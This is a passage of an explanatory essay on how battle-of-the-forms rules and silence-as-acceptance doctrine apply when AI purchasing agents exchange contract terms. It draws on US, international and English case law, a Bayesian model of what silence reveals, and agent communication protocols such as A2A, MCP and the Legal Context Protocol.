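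1. Did the reply definitely accept the offer within a reasonable time? If so, it can form a contract even though it adds or changes terms. If not, only the parties' later conduct can form one.
2. Did the reply make acceptance expressly conditional on the other side's assent to the new terms? If so, the forms make no contract unless the other side gives that assent.
3. Are both sides merchants? If not, the new terms are only proposals, which the other side has to accept separately.
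4. Did the offer limit acceptance to its own terms, or would the new term materially alter the deal? Either is enough to keep the term out.
5. Did the other side object, in advance or within a reasonable time after learning of the new term? If it did not, the term becomes part of the contract.
6. If the forms made no contract, did both sides act as though they had one? If so, the contract consists of the terms on which the forms agree, plus the default terms in the Code.

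The seller's acknowledgement of the sensor order passes the first question because it matches the order on goods, quantity and price. A reply that changes the price usually fails. In an example from Murray's *Prior Posts*, a buyer orders a measuring device at $180,000 and the seller acknowledges the order at $200,000. They have not agreed on a price, so it is hard to call the reply a definite acceptance.

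A merchant's silence adds terms to a contract only once the parties have a deal, and only if the terms do not materially alter it. This is a limited exception to the general rule that silence is not acceptance. The Code's official commentary, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, calls it "both fair and commercially sound" to infer assent when no answer comes. Terms that can be added this way include interest on overdue invoices and a deadline for complaints within the customary range. A term is material if including it without the other side's express awareness would cause "surprise or hardship". Examples include a clause that removes the standard warranties and one that lets the seller cancel if the buyer pays a single invoice late.

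It makes sense to limit the exception to minor terms because merchants often don't read the small print. If a term is ordinary and little money is at stake, a wrong guess about what the silent firm wanted does little harm, and making firms answer every clause would cost more. If the term decides who bears a $90,000 loss, a wrong guess is expensive, and it is reasonable to expect the firm that wants the term to ask for agreement. The supplier in our running example likewise could not use section 2-207 to impose its renewal price, because a higher price is not a minor addition to a deal the firm has already made.

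The Code defines a merchant as someone who deals in goods of the kind or claims special knowledge of them. It also counts people who employ an agent or broker who claims that knowledge by occupation. A seller might argue that a consumer who shops through an expert AI agent is therefore a merchant and must either object to new terms or accept them. The argument is weak because software has no occupation and the consumer still knows nothing about the trade.

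### Is a cap on damages a minor term?

The sensor order raises the fourth question, on which courts disagree. The official commentary supports both sides, because it treats the removal of standard warranties as material but lists a clause "limiting remedy in a reasonable manner" among the terms that silence can add. Marks's *The Limits of Limiting Liability in the Battle of the Forms* sorts the decisions into three groups. Some courts treat every clause limiting liability as material, so the manufacturer can claim $90,000. Others treat none as material, so silence adds the cap and the manufacturer gets $20,000. The rest ask whether the particular clause would cause surprise or hardship, which the manufacturer would have to prove.

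The Third Circuit's decision in *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991) favours the buyer. Step-Saver, which assembled computer systems for doctors' and lawyers' offices, ordered copies of a program by telephone and then sent purchase orders. The software company shipped the copies with invoices that matched the orders, but a licence printed on each box disclaimed nearly all warranties and limited the buyer's remedy to replacing a faulty disk. When Step-Saver's customers complained that the systems did not work, the company relied on the licence. The court held that the disclaimer and the limit on remedies would substantially change how the two firms shared risk, so neither had become part of the contract.

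That reasoning fits the sensors well, because a $20 part can do far more than $20 of damage, and a cap at the price moves almost all the risk to the buyer. The seller can cite another section of the Code that allows parties to limit remedies in this way, but that section doesn't establish that this manufacturer agreed to the cap.

A court would consider the arbitration clause separately, and courts disagree about those clauses too. Some have treated them as material in themselves, while others hold that federal protection for arbitration clauses forbids this. A court could therefore exclude the cap but enforce the arbitration clause, and an arbitrator could then still award the full $90,000.

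### When the forms contradict each other

So far the seller's terms have been additional, because they covered points the order did not mention. Suppose instead that the manufacturer's order reserves all the remedies the law provides. The seller's cap then contradicts the order, which makes it a different term, and the Code is less clear about what happens to it. In New York's text, only "additional" terms can enter a contract through a merchant's silence, whereas the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-207* covers "additional or different" terms.

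Most American courts apply the knock-out rule, under which conflicting terms cancel each other and the Code's default terms replace them. The official commentary supports this with a presumption that each firm objects to any clause that conflicts with its own. The agent's failure to object therefore cannot count as the manufacturer's consent to the cap.

FindLaw reproduces *Ionics, Inc. v. Elmwood Sensors, Inc*, a 1997 federal appeals ruling on similar facts, in which each company had tried to treat the other's silence as consent. Ionics bought thermostats from Elmwood for its water dispensers, and several of the dispensers caught fire. Ionics had reserved every legal remedy in its order form and had written to Elmwood that it would assume agreement unless Elmwood objected in writing. In its acknowledgement, Elmwood limited its liability and said Ionics would be accepting those limits unless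 it rejected them in writing within ten days.

Elmwood argued that Ionics had accepted the limits by taking the goods, and a 1962 decision of the same court supported that argument. The judges overruled the decision. They reasoned that firms often don't read each other's forms, so Elmwood's approach would let the sender of the last form rewrite the contract. They thought it more reasonable to infer that each firm still objected to the other's contradictory terms. On this reasoning, the manufacturer whose order reserved all remedies can claim the full $90,000.

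A minority of courts keep the term in the original offer, reasoning that a contradictory reply cannot displace it. The two approaches give the same result for the sensors because the order reserved only what the law already provides. They would differ if the order had required a five-year guarantee and the acknowledgement had offered one year. The manufacturer would then keep its five-year guarantee under the minority approach but have only the Code's standard warranties under the knock-out rule.

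### "Expressly conditional" replies

A seller may try to avoid all this by writing that it accepts the order only if the buyer agrees to its terms. Courts disagree about what makes such a reply "expressly conditional". Some have found it enough that a term alters the deal solely to the other side's disadvantage. Others look for particular phrases, such as a statement that the seller accepts orders only on its own terms. In *Step-Saver*, the Third Circuit went further and required the seller to show that it was unwilling to go ahead without its terms. The software company had twice asked Step-Saver to sign an agreement containing similar limits, and kept selling to Step-Saver after it refused.

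If the reply is conditional and the manufacturer never assents, the forms don't create a contract. But the firms then ship, receive and pay for the sensors, and under the sixth question that conduct creates one. The cap is in only one form, so it isn't part of the contract, and the manufacturer can claim $90,000 even if the order never mentioned damages.

So a seller that insists on its own terms and ships anyway can end up worse off than one that simply lists them, because a court might find the cap in an ordinary acknowledgement minor. But the insistent seller is free to withdraw before shipping. If the market price of sensors doubles the day after the order, it can refuse to ship without breaching a contract, because none exists yet.

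### Terms that arrive with the goods

American courts disagree about terms that a firm doesn't send before shipping. In *Step-Saver*, the court treated the licence on the box as another form in a battle of forms. It also rejected the argument that Step-Saver had accepted the licence by continuing to order after seeing it many times. Repeatedly sending a form shows only that the sender wants its terms to apply. If a sales agent attaches the same cap to 5,000 acknowledgements, the repetition does not make the cap part of the contract.

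Five years later, in *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that came inside a software box. Matthew Zeidenberg had bought a consumer edition of a telephone database and resold its contents online, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. Judge Easterbrook held that a seller may propose a contract that the buyer accepts by using the product after a chance to read the terms and return it. Zeidenberg could not have missed the licence, because the program displayed it and would not run until he indicated acceptance. Easterbrook distinguished *Step-Saver* as a dispute over incompatible forms and wrote that section 2-207 was "irrelevant" where there was only one form.

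A year later, Easterbrook extended the ruling to a sale with no such screen. In the Seventh Circuit's *Hill v. Gateway 2000, Inc.* (1997), the Hills ordered a computer by telephone. It came with a list of terms, including an arbitration clause, that would apply unless they returned it within 30 days. They noticed the list but did not read it closely, and they kept the computer. Easterbrook held that they had accepted all the terms by keeping it. He thought it would be absurd to make sales staff read four pages of terms over the telephone.

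According to the Hawaii State Legislature's text of the commentary, section 2-207 covers an oral agreement after which "one or both" of the parties send written terms, so it does not require two forms. The point about telephone sales is a good one, but it does not show otherwise. The court in *Hill* avoided the section only by treating the contract as formed at the end of the 30 days instead of when the customer ordered. Other courts have been unconvinced. *My Favorite Case to Teach* (2017) cites a search that found 26 cases treating *Hill* negatively. In the Kansas case *Wachter Management Co v Dexter Chaney* (2006), a software company negotiated a written contract and then shipped the software with a licence in the package. The court held that the buyer had not agreed to the licence by carrying on with the contract.

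Suppose the seller's agent had confirmed the sensor order without mentioning the cap, and the cap appeared in a file delivered with the goods. A court that follows *Step-Saver* would probably exclude the cap, while one that follows *Hill* might hold that the manufacturer accepted it by keeping the sensors past a return deadline. The result under *Hill* would be harsh for an automated buyer, because the warehouse system may send the parts to the production line before the purchasing agent opens the file. The Hills at least knew before ordering that the carton would include some important terms.

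### International sales

Article 19 of the CISG starts from the mirror-image rule but makes an exception for minor changes, which become part of the contract unless the offeror objects without undue delay. It lists changes that count as material, including those to price, payment, delivery, liability and the settlement of disputes. The cap and the arbitration clause are both on the list, so neither can enter the contract through silence alone. Under the convention, the cap is therefore not a minor change, while in an American court the parties would have to argue the point.

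It does not settle what happens when the goods are then delivered. UNCITRAL notes in its digest of decisions that the convention has no special rule for conflicting standard terms. Some courts treat performance as acceptance of the last offer and apply that firm's terms, which caps the manufacturer's claim at $20,000. Others apply the knock-out rule, keeping only the terms on which the firms substantially agreed and replacing the rest with the convention's own rules, under which the claim can reach $90,000. CISG-online's *"Battle of the forms" under the CISG* lists a Dutch appeal court that applied the knock-out rule in 2019 without mentioning the last-offer approach, while Austria's Supreme Court had left the choice open in 2001. Van Alstine, in *The Unified Field Solution to the Battle of the Forms*, argues that both approaches are too simple.

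Article 2.1.22 of the UNIDROIT Principles covers conflicting forms. If both parties use standard terms and agree on everything else, they have a contract on the points they agreed and on any standard terms that are "common in substance". A party can prevent this by clearly indicating in advance that it does not intend to be bound by such a contract, or by informing the other party afterwards without undue delay. Under this rule, the cap is not part of the contract because it appears in only one set of terms, so the manufacturer can claim $90,000.

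The manufacturer could do worse under these principles if it had no standard terms, because Article 2.1.22 applies only when both sides use them. Otherwise, under the ordinary rule on modified acceptances, the acknowledgement is a counter-offer, and the manufacturer may accept the cap by taking delivery. A firm whose agent orders in plain messages, with no terms attached, would therefore lose a protection that standard terms would have given it even if nobody had read them.

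### Standing objections

An agent can easily add a sentence to every order stating that its principal objects to any term not in the order. Section 2-207 allows a party to object to a new term before receiving it, so the manufacturer's silence would never add anything to the contract. Human buyers already use such clauses, as Ionics did, but agents could make them universal, and the fifth question would then rarely matter. Firms would lose some convenient small terms, such as interest on late invoices, unless they agreed to them openly.

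English courts also give weight to objections of this kind. In *Tullow*, the High Court quoted an email from an earlier case, in which the oil company BP said that neither a failure to respond nor performance of the agreement would count as accepting new terms. The judge in the earlier case had relied on the email as evidence of what the parties intended. In a 2010 dispute over truck sensors, described in Pinsent Masons' *Battle of the forms ends without terms and conditions victor*, the court applied neither side's terms. The buyer wanted unlimited liability and the seller wanted to exclude consequential losses. According to Building Law Monthly's *Battle of the Forms*, their negotiations had made clear that neither would contract on the other's terms, so the judge used the terms implied by the Sale of Goods Act. If both agents in our example had sent firm standing objections, the manufacturer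 might avoid the cap in England too.

The judges in *Ionics* relied on the fact that people don't read forms, but a purchasing agent may read the whole acknowledgement, record "liability capped at price" in its log and still not object. The manufacturer will then find it harder to claim surprise in an American court that looks for it, although it can still show hardship. A firm should not lose protection merely because its software reads carefully, but it could avoid the risk by telling its agent to object to any cap it finds.

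### Endless counter-offers

Under the last-shot rule, each firm has a reason to instruct its agent to answer every form with one of its own. Human staff eventually stop because they have other work to do, but two agents could exchange hundreds of forms in a minute and finish only when one reaches a message limit or a separate program dispatches the goods. If the seller ships just after receiving the manufacturer's form, it has probably accepted the manufacturer's terms. If the seller sends another acknowledgement first and the manufacturer then takes delivery, the cap applies. The rule's main advantage is certainty, but it provides little when a few milliseconds can make a $70,000 difference and the firms' computers may disagree about which message arrived last.

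The knock-out rule works much better. However many forms the agents exchange, the court looks for the terms that all the forms share, so neither firm gains by sending another.

An English court might also doubt that a form attached to every message is a real counter-offer. In *Tullow*, the parties had negotiated terms and signed a purchase order for pipes. When an employee of the seller returned the signed order, she enclosed the company's standard conditions out of habit. The judge called this an administrative exercise with no contractual effect. But those parties had already agreed specific terms. If two agents have exchanged only templates, a court can hardly ignore all of them.

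A signed framework agreement is a more reliable way to stop the exchange. The High Court describes a 2021 appeal in which a buyer, TRW, had signed a document accepting Panasonic's conditions for their whole business relationship. TRW later sent purchase orders on its own terms, but Panasonic's conditions still governed. People at the firms whose agents exchange forms could likewise agree once on liability and arbitration, and leave the agents to negotiate only quantities, prices and dates.

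### A condition in every message

If both agents mark every message "expressly conditional on your assent to our terms", an American court will not treat their forms as a contract. Until the sensors ship, the seller is free to sell them elsewhere, even if the manufacturer has planned a month's production around them. Once they ship, the Code's default terms apply and the seller loses its cap on damages. Each firm's lawyers may still believe that the phrase protects them.

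The seller could also use software to enforce its condition, by programming its warehouse system to hold the sensors until the manufacturer's agent explicitly accepts the cap. The software company in *Step-Saver* never withheld its product until the buyer accepted its terms. If the manufacturer's agent had authority to accept the cap and did so, the manufacturer could recover no more than $20,000, whether or not its silence would have counted as agreement.

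## How much does an agent's silence reveal about what its principal wants?

An agent's silence is strong evidence that its principal wants a deal only if the agent would almost certainly have objected to an unwanted one. Contract law often leaves courts to judge how strong this evidence is. Under the American exception for past dealings, for example, a court asks whether the sender could reasonably expect the recipient to speak up. But with a few assumptions about the agent, we can calculate how often a sender who treats silence as agreement would be right.

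### Two sellers

Suppose a packaging company sends 1,000 renewal offers to regular customers, who have agreed that each offer takes effect unless their AI agent objects. The customers want 500 of the renewals. Their agents never object to a renewal the customer wants, and they object to 98% of the others, missing 2% because of crashes, lost messages and similar faults. The company therefore hears nothing about 510 offers, of which 500 are wanted and 10 are not. If it treats every silence as a yes, it is right 98% of the time.

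A software seller sends 1,000 offers to strangers under the same rule, and the strangers want only 100 of them. Spam filters and faults stop the strangers' agents from objecting to 20% of the unwanted offers. The seller therefore hears nothing about 280 offers, of which 100 are wanted and 180 are not. If it treats each silence as a yes, it will be right only 36% of the time.

The general formula uses three numbers. Let p be the share of such offers that the principal would want, a the chance that the agent stays silent when the principal wants the offer, and r the chance that it stays silent when the principal does not. Then:

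P(wanted given silence) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)r)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The numerator is the share of all offers that are both wanted and unanswered, and the denominator is the share that are unanswered, whether wanted or not. For the packaging company, p = 0.5, a = 1 and r = 0.02, which gives 0.5 / 0.51, or about 0.98. For the software seller, p = 0.1, a = 1 and r = 0.2, which gives 0.1 / 0.28, or about 0.36.

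How much a seller learns from silence depends on the ratio of a to r, which is 50 for the packaging company and 5 for the software seller. A crashed agent is silent whatever the offer contains, so a and r are both 1, the probability stays at p, and the seller learns nothing about what the principal wants.

Silence can be evidence that a principal doesn't want a deal. In ordinary business, people tend to answer offers they want and ignore the rest. Suppose an agent stays silent on 5% of the offers its principal wants and 90% of those its principal doesn't want. Silence then lowers the probability that an offer is wanted from 50% to about 5%. An agent that follows this ordinary practice will mislead a seller who treats silence as acceptance, even if the agent is working perfectly.

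The seller usually can't work out r from its own records. The software seller sees 28% of its offers go unanswered, but it would see the same figure if the buyers wanted about 27% of the offers and their agents missed only 2% of the unwanted ones. In that case, about 95% of the silences would follow wanted offers. The buyer is in a better position because it can send its own agent test offers that the agent should refuse and count how many go unanswered.

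### The cost of a wrong guess

Let G be the principal's gain from a wanted deal, L its loss from an unwanted one, and q the probability from the formula. If silence counts as acceptance, the principal gets qG − (1 − q)L on average from each unanswered offer. If silence counts as refusal, the principal gets nothing. Treating silence as acceptance therefore benefits the principal only if q is greater than L / (L + G).

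If a wanted deal brings $10 and an unwanted one costs $100, the threshold is 100 / 110, or about 0.91. The packaging company's customers are above it and gain an average of about $7.84 per unanswered offer. The software seller's targets are far below it and lose about $61 per offer.

The threshold is lower when mistakes are easy to undo. If the buyer could cancel an unwanted subscription at a cost of $5, the threshold would fall to 0.33, and even the software seller's offers would narrowly pass. This is a good reason to treat a monthly renewal differently from a one-year commitment. But a right to cancel helps only if someone notices the subscription, and faults in agent systems can go unnoticed for weeks.

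Default-accept can pass the threshold and still be worse than default-reject, because under default-reject a working agent would send an acceptance whenever its principal wanted the deal. Suppose the packaging customers' 2% failure rate comes entirely from outages, which are as likely to affect wanted offers as unwanted ones. Under default-accept, the customers gain an average of $5 per offer from wanted deals and lose $1 from unwanted ones, for a net gain of $4. Under default-reject, they miss the 2% of wanted deals offered during outages but make no unwanted ones, for a net gain of $4.90.

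The two rules produce different deals only when an agent is down, and its silence then carries no information about what its customer wants. So if replies cost nothing, default-accept is the better rule only when p itself is above the threshold. With these stakes, customers would have to want more than 91% of the offers.

### Who pays for the reply?

The main economic argument for silent acceptance is that replying takes time and effort. The legal scholar Katz asked when the law should treat silence as acceptance in *Transaction Costs and the Legal Mechanics of Exchange* (1993), and summarised the analysis in *When Should an Offer Stick?* (1996). A rule that requires a reply to accept makes agreements harder to form, while one that requires a reply to refuse makes offers harder to turn down and leads to more deals. If acceptance is likely enough, the second rule is more efficient because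 it saves messages. For example, when recipients want 900 out of 1,000 offers, they send 100 refusals instead of 900 acceptances.

For AI agents, the saving from not having to reply is often too small to justify the risk. Suppose the packaging customers want 80% of the offers, and the stakes and the outage rate stay the same. Default-accept is then better for them only if each reply costs more than about 41 cents. A manager writing an email uses more than 41 cents of working time, but an agent that has already read the offer can usually reply for much less.

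The rule also affects who benefits from a deal. Katz points out that if refusing costs recipients something, the person making the offer can take a larger share of the gains. Suppose it costs a manager $5 in time to refuse an offer that would leave the firm $4 worse off. Letting the deal go through is cheaper, and a seller who knows this can set its price accordingly. Some of the additional deals are therefore ones the buyer would rather not have made.

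Katz also criticises the usual explanation for the rule that silence is not acceptance. The explanation is that people have too many other reasons to stay silent, so r is high in the formula. But r depends partly on the law. If courts began to bind people who ignored offers, people would take more care to refuse unwanted offers, r would fall and silence would become better evidence of consent. Lawmakers therefore can't choose a rule just by looking at what silence means now, because the rule may change that meaning.

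This criticism applies only partly to AI agents. A firm can adapt quickly to a new rule by instructing its agent to object to every offer outside its mandate, which would reduce the silences caused by ignored offers. But the instruction has no effect while the agent is down, so the law cannot bring r below the rate of outages unless it also pushes firms to build more reliable systems.

### Cheap offers

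Sellers adapt as well. If a seller sends 10,000 unwanted offers to agents with an r of 0.02, it will get about 200 contracts under a default-accept rule. At one cent per message, the campaign costs $100. If each contract earns the seller $50, the campaign brings in $10,000. Under a default-reject rule, the same outages would produce no contracts.

As these offers multiply, p falls. With an r of 0.02 and the same $10 and $100 stakes, silence no longer passes the threshold once buyers want fewer than one in six offers. If they want only one in 1,000, a seller who treats silence as a yes is right about 5% of the time, even though the agents are as reliable as the packaging customers' agents. A default-accept rule is therefore unsafe even for an agent with a low failure rate if anyone can send it offers. The risk is smaller between firms that already trade, especially if their contract limits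 what each may propose.

A seller can also raise r, for example by setting a short deadline over a holiday weekend or by sending enough messages to hit the agent's rate limit. Even without such tricks, failures tend to cluster. An r of 0.02 could mean that an agent is down for one week a year, so 10,000 offers sent to it on a single day would produce either no unwanted contracts or 10,000.

Economists have found similar problems with other rules that let sellers bind buyers without their consent. Bar-Gill and Bebchuk (2007), in *Consent and Exchange*, modelled a rule under which a seller can provide a product unasked and then charge the buyer a court's estimate of what it is worth to them. The court knows only the average value, so buyers who value the product less than average may avoid the market, even if it is worth more to them than it costs to make.

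The rule also attracts sellers with poor products. Suppose courts value a machine part at $70, and one seller makes a bad version that costs $40 to produce and is worth only $30 to the buyer. Forcing a sale at $70 would earn the seller $30 and cost the buyer $40, so the buyer would do better to pay the seller $35 not to force the sale.

A buyer with a working agent is safer under a default-accept rule than in this model, because the agent can refuse. When the agent is down, the buyer may be worse off than in the model, because the seller rather than a court sets the price.

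### When a missing message carries information

When messages between programs can take any amount of time, silence from a slow program looks the same as silence from a crashed one. Engineers therefore often use failure detectors, which contact other programs at regular intervals and flag any that miss a deadline as possibly crashed. A shorter deadline catches crashes sooner but also flags more programs that are merely slow.

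Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, worked out when a missing message carries information. In their model, the programs share a clock and every message arrives within a fixed time. Suppose a program never fails and must send a message whenever some condition is false. If no message arrives by the deadline, the receiver can infer that the condition is true. The silence is informative only because the receiver would otherwise have heard something. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) credits the idea of these "null messages" to the computer scientist Lamport.

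If the sender can crash, the receiver can infer from silence only that the condition is true or the sender has failed. Goren and Moses count a program as knowing something only if it is true in every possible history that fits what the program has observed. By that standard, the packaging company does not know that a silent customer wants to renew, because a crash remains possible. The 98% figure measures how likely a wanted renewal is compared with a failure.

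The receiver can regain certainty if several programs stay silent together. Suppose at most f programs can fail, and f + 1 programs each have a duty to report a problem. If none of them reports one, the receiver can infer that there is no problem because, as *Fire!* (2021) explains, at least one of them must be working. Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir.

Their main application is databases that must all complete a transaction or all abandon it. In a group of ten databases, of which at most two can crash, nine send their yes votes to the tenth, which then notifies two of them. Those two and the tenth form the choir, and each must send an error message in the third round if a vote or notification is missing. A database that receives no message in that round completes the transaction. When everything works, the procedure takes 11 messages and three rounds, compared with 14 rounds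 for the best earlier method that used as few messages.

In this procedure, silence leads to approval only after each database has voted yes. The databases learn from the silence that the votes are complete, so it replaces messages that would have repeated what some of them already knew. This is quite different from a supplier inferring a yes from an unanswered notice when no one has ever given one.

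Goren and Moses also prove that a program cannot learn another's vote through silence alone unless enough programs have heard about the vote or crashed. So a single agent that may crash cannot give a supplier certainty by staying silent.

A firm could build its own choir by having several agents check each notice and instructing each one to object if the firm does not want the deal. But the guarantee depends on a limit on how many agents can fail. If they all use the same AI model from the same provider, one outage can prevent all of them from objecting.

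Reminders have a similar weakness. If the software seller sent each offer three times, and the failures were independent, the chance of hearing nothing about an unwanted offer would fall from 0.2 to 0.008. About 93% of the silences would then follow wanted offers, which is above the 91% threshold. But the failures are not independent if the buyer retired the agent months ago, because the agent will then answer none of the three messages.

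For an agent's silence to be reliable evidence that its principal wants a deal, four conditions have to hold:

1. Both sides know the deadline and how long a message can take to arrive.
2. The offer reaches the agent, and any objection would reach the sender.
3. The agent is working and able to reply before the deadline.
4. Both sides follow a shared rule under which the agent must object if its principal does not want the deal.

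In our running example, only the 48-hour deadline is clear. The supplier doesn't know whether its notice reached a working agent, and the two sides never agreed on a rule about objecting. The agent could have been working properly and following an instruction to ignore unsolicited price changes.

For a purchasing agent's silence to show that the firm agrees, the agent has to object whenever it is unsure what the firm wants. In Goren and Moses' proof, the sender must likewise send a message unless it knows that the condition is true. If the agent objects only when it is sure that the firm would refuse, its silence may just mean that it could not decide.

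An agent can also be running and still misread an offer or its instructions. Computer scientists call a program Byzantine if it may depart from its instructions in any way, including by giving wrong answers. *Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case* (2019) extends the silent choir to such programs, but still assumes that only a limited number are faulty and that the others follow the rules. Several agents that share a model could all misread the same clause, and each would still report that it was working normally.

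A sender can check some of these conditions directly. Suppose the software seller asked each agent to confirm, just before the deadline, that it had read the offer and could object. If the seller counted silence as acceptance only after that confirmation, and this cut r from 0.2 to 0.01, about 92% of the remaining silences would be in response to offers the principal wanted, just enough to pass the threshold. But an agent that can send the confirmation could also accept or decline the offer in the same message.

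## What do agent protocols do when no answer comes?

Most protocols that AI agents use to communicate treat a missing answer as no agreement. A protocol is a published set of message types, with rules for when programs may send them. If the supplier's agent and the purchasing agent followed the same protocol, it could supply the rule about objecting that their firms never agreed on. But protocols for messages and tasks mostly track whether a job is finished, and they let developers decide how long to wait. Protocols for contract terms deal with assent more directly, and one treats going ahead with a purchase as consent to the seller's terms.

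### A missed deadline in the Contract Net

Reid Smith published the Contract Net in 1980 as a way for programs to share out work. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, issued its own version in 2002. An agent with a job to assign sends several others a call for proposals with a deadline, and each recipient can bid or refuse. After the deadline, the first agent accepts one bid, several or none, and tells each bidder the result. Once the first agent accepts a bid, that bidder is committed to doing the job.

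The FIPA Contract Net Interaction Protocol sets a deadline for bids because the agent offering a job could otherwise wait forever for a reply. An agent that stays silent drops out of the bidding, and late bids get an automatic rejection. The silent agent loses only the chance to win the job, so the agent offering it doesn't need to know whether the silent agent crashed, lost the message or had no interest.

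Bidders have less protection, because the Contract Net sets no deadline for choosing among the bids. Suppose the purchasing agent asks three suppliers for quotes by noon, one quotes $20 a part, and the agent then goes quiet. That supplier must keep the stock available or risk an acceptance that arrives after prices have risen. FIPA's message format lets any sender name a time by which it would like a reply, but the Contract Net sets no consequence for missing it. The supplier would do better to put an expiry date in the bid.

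### Waiting, rejected and cancelled in A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for agents that different organisations run. One agent gives another a task, and the second reports the task's state. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, defines the main states. "Submitted" means the second agent has acknowledged the task, "working" means it is processing the task, and "input required" means it needs something more from the user. The Agentic AI Foundation lists a further state in version 1.0 for tasks that need authentication. A task ends when it is completed, cancelled or rejected, or when it fails, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

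These states describe the progress of a task and don't show whether an agent has agreed to an offer. Suppose the supplier's agent sends the purchasing agent a task to consider the renewal at the higher price. "Submitted" would be an acknowledgement of receipt, which is not acceptance under UNIDROIT's rules. "Completed" would show that the purchasing agent had finished considering the offer, perhaps by deciding against it. "Rejected" might mean only that the purchasing agent does not handle renewals. The supplier has to read the content of the reply to find out whether the offer was accepted.

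None of the states has a time limit, so a task can wait for input indefinitely, and developers have to decide when an agent should give up and what it should do then. A state can also be out of date, because a program that crashes may leave its last report in place. A supplier that checks after 47 hours and finds the task still marked "working" can't be sure that any program is still processing it.

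### Three answers to a request for input

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application, called the client, to outside tools and data sources, called servers. A server sometimes needs information from the user partway through a job. MCP's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, gives the client three possible answers. "Accept" means the user explicitly approved the request and submitted any data. "Decline" means the user explicitly refused. "Cancel" means the user made no explicit choice, for example because they closed the window, they pressed Escape or the browser failed to load the page. The server might respond to a refusal by offering alternatives, and to a cancellation by asking again later.

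This separation prevents a closed window from counting as either a yes or a final no. But "cancel" is still a message the client has to send, and if a manager never looks at the form, the client may have nothing to report.

Before the July revision of the Model Context Protocol, a server could send the client a question while a job was running. Under the protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server instead ends the call by returning a list of what it needs. The client collects the answers and makes the call again. Servers must not assume that the client will do either, so an unanswered question leaves no job running and does not count as approval.

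The protocol still does not set how long to wait. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) advises developers to set a timeout for every request, without suggesting a length, and to cancel the request when the time runs out. That advice does not apply while the user thinks, because under the new design no call is in progress then. A server can limit the wait by putting a "short expiry" on the data that the client must return, but its developers again choose the length. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) reports that the revision also removed "ping", a message programs had used to check that the other side was still responding.

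Longer jobs use an optional extension instead. The server gives the client a reference number, which the client uses to keep checking the job's status. If the job needs input, it waits in a state like A2A's.

An "accept" is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Servers can suggest default values, and clients that support defaults should fill them in beforehand. A user who presses "Submit" could therefore send a form in which "renew automatically" was already set to yes. The client must let users review and change their answers, but in the JustAnswer case a pre-ticked box did not count as the customer's own tick. The answer may not even come from a person, since the client can gather information "from the user or other sources". When a server sends the user to an outside web page, "accept" shows only that the user agreed to go there, not that they completed a payment on it.

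### Proposals that stand unless someone objects

Some blockchain systems deliberately treat silence as acceptance. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check, which makes it slow. "Optimistic rollups" such as Arbitrum and Optimism process transactions separately and post the results to the Ethereum blockchain. A result stands unless someone successfully challenges it within a set window, typically about a week. The proposer posts a bond, which they can lose if a challenge succeeds. UMA's optimistic oracle, which brings outside facts onto a blockchain, works similarly. Someone asserts a fact and posts a bond, and anyone who disagrees can dispute it by posting a matching bond before the window closes. If there is a dispute, holders of UMA's tokens vote on who was right.

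A bond makes silence more informative because it discourages people from making proposals that deserve an objection. Let u be the chance that nobody objects to a bad proposal, G the sender's gain if it goes through, and B the bond that the sender loses if someone objects. On average, a bad proposal loses money for the sender when:

(1 − u)B > uG

In the earlier example of a seller who sent 10,000 unwanted offers, the buyers' agents missed 2% of them and each contract earned the seller $50. A bond of just over $1 per offer would have removed the profit. If the agents had missed 20%, the bond would have had to exceed $12.50. If the seller knows that a particular agent is down, u is 1 and no bond is large enough.

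The comparison with contracts has limits. Anyone with the data can recheck a rollup's result, so one honest and competent watcher can be enough to catch an error, as in Goren and Moses' silent choir. But only the buyer's side knows whether the buyer wants a renewal, so if the buyer's agent is down, nobody else can object for it.

A false result also deserves a penalty, whereas a seller that offers an unwanted renewal has usually done nothing wrong. The packaging company in the earlier example received 490 objections to its 1,000 offers, so losing a bond of just over $1 for each objection would have cost it about $500. That may be a reasonable price for the right to treat silence as acceptance. But the bond would not help the ten customers whose agents missed an unwanted offer, unless they could claim against it after the window closed.

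### A standard place for the terms

Other protocols deal with the terms on which agents trade. The research firm Four Pillars gives the example of a company whose purchasing agent buys a dataset from an Indian supplier in seconds, without human review. Half the files are corrupt. The company has a record of its payment, but not of the terms that applied, and the supplier may have changed them since.

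The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution, and the blockchain company Integra Ledger released the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026 to fill this gap. Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among its founding contributors. A preview draft, labeled version 1.4 on the protocol's site, has only one basic requirement. According to *The Standard*, a seller must publish a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file must link to the seller's terms as a separate, downloadable document. The draft also describes four optional levels, which *Levels of Trust* matches to the stakes, from a $20 purchase to a $5 million contract.

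At the first level, the seller provides only the link. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1* describes an agent that fetches the file, reads the terms and then buys or declines. It states that "Proceeding constitutes consent" and recommends this level for purchases of low to moderate value, such as commodities and standard subscriptions. An earlier draft of the protocol also treated the transaction itself as proof at its lowest tier, labelled "Implicit".

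Accounts of the launched version describe the same rule. Four Pillars reports that proceeding counts as consent, and Quicklizard, a pricing-software company, calls this "implicit consent" in its article *The Legal Context Protocol*.

The legal appendix to the Legal Context Protocol's preview draft, *Appendix E*, is more cautious. It explains that the law on implied acceptance developed around human parties and that there is "no binding authority" on whether an agent's purchase at this level binds its principal. The American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, claims that the protocol can prove what the parties agreed, but does not claim that it makes the agreement enforceable.

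### Does the first level show assent?

American courts look for both notice and assent. The first level can provide good notice because an agent that follows the draft's steps downloads the terms before it buys, and the seller's server log may record the download.

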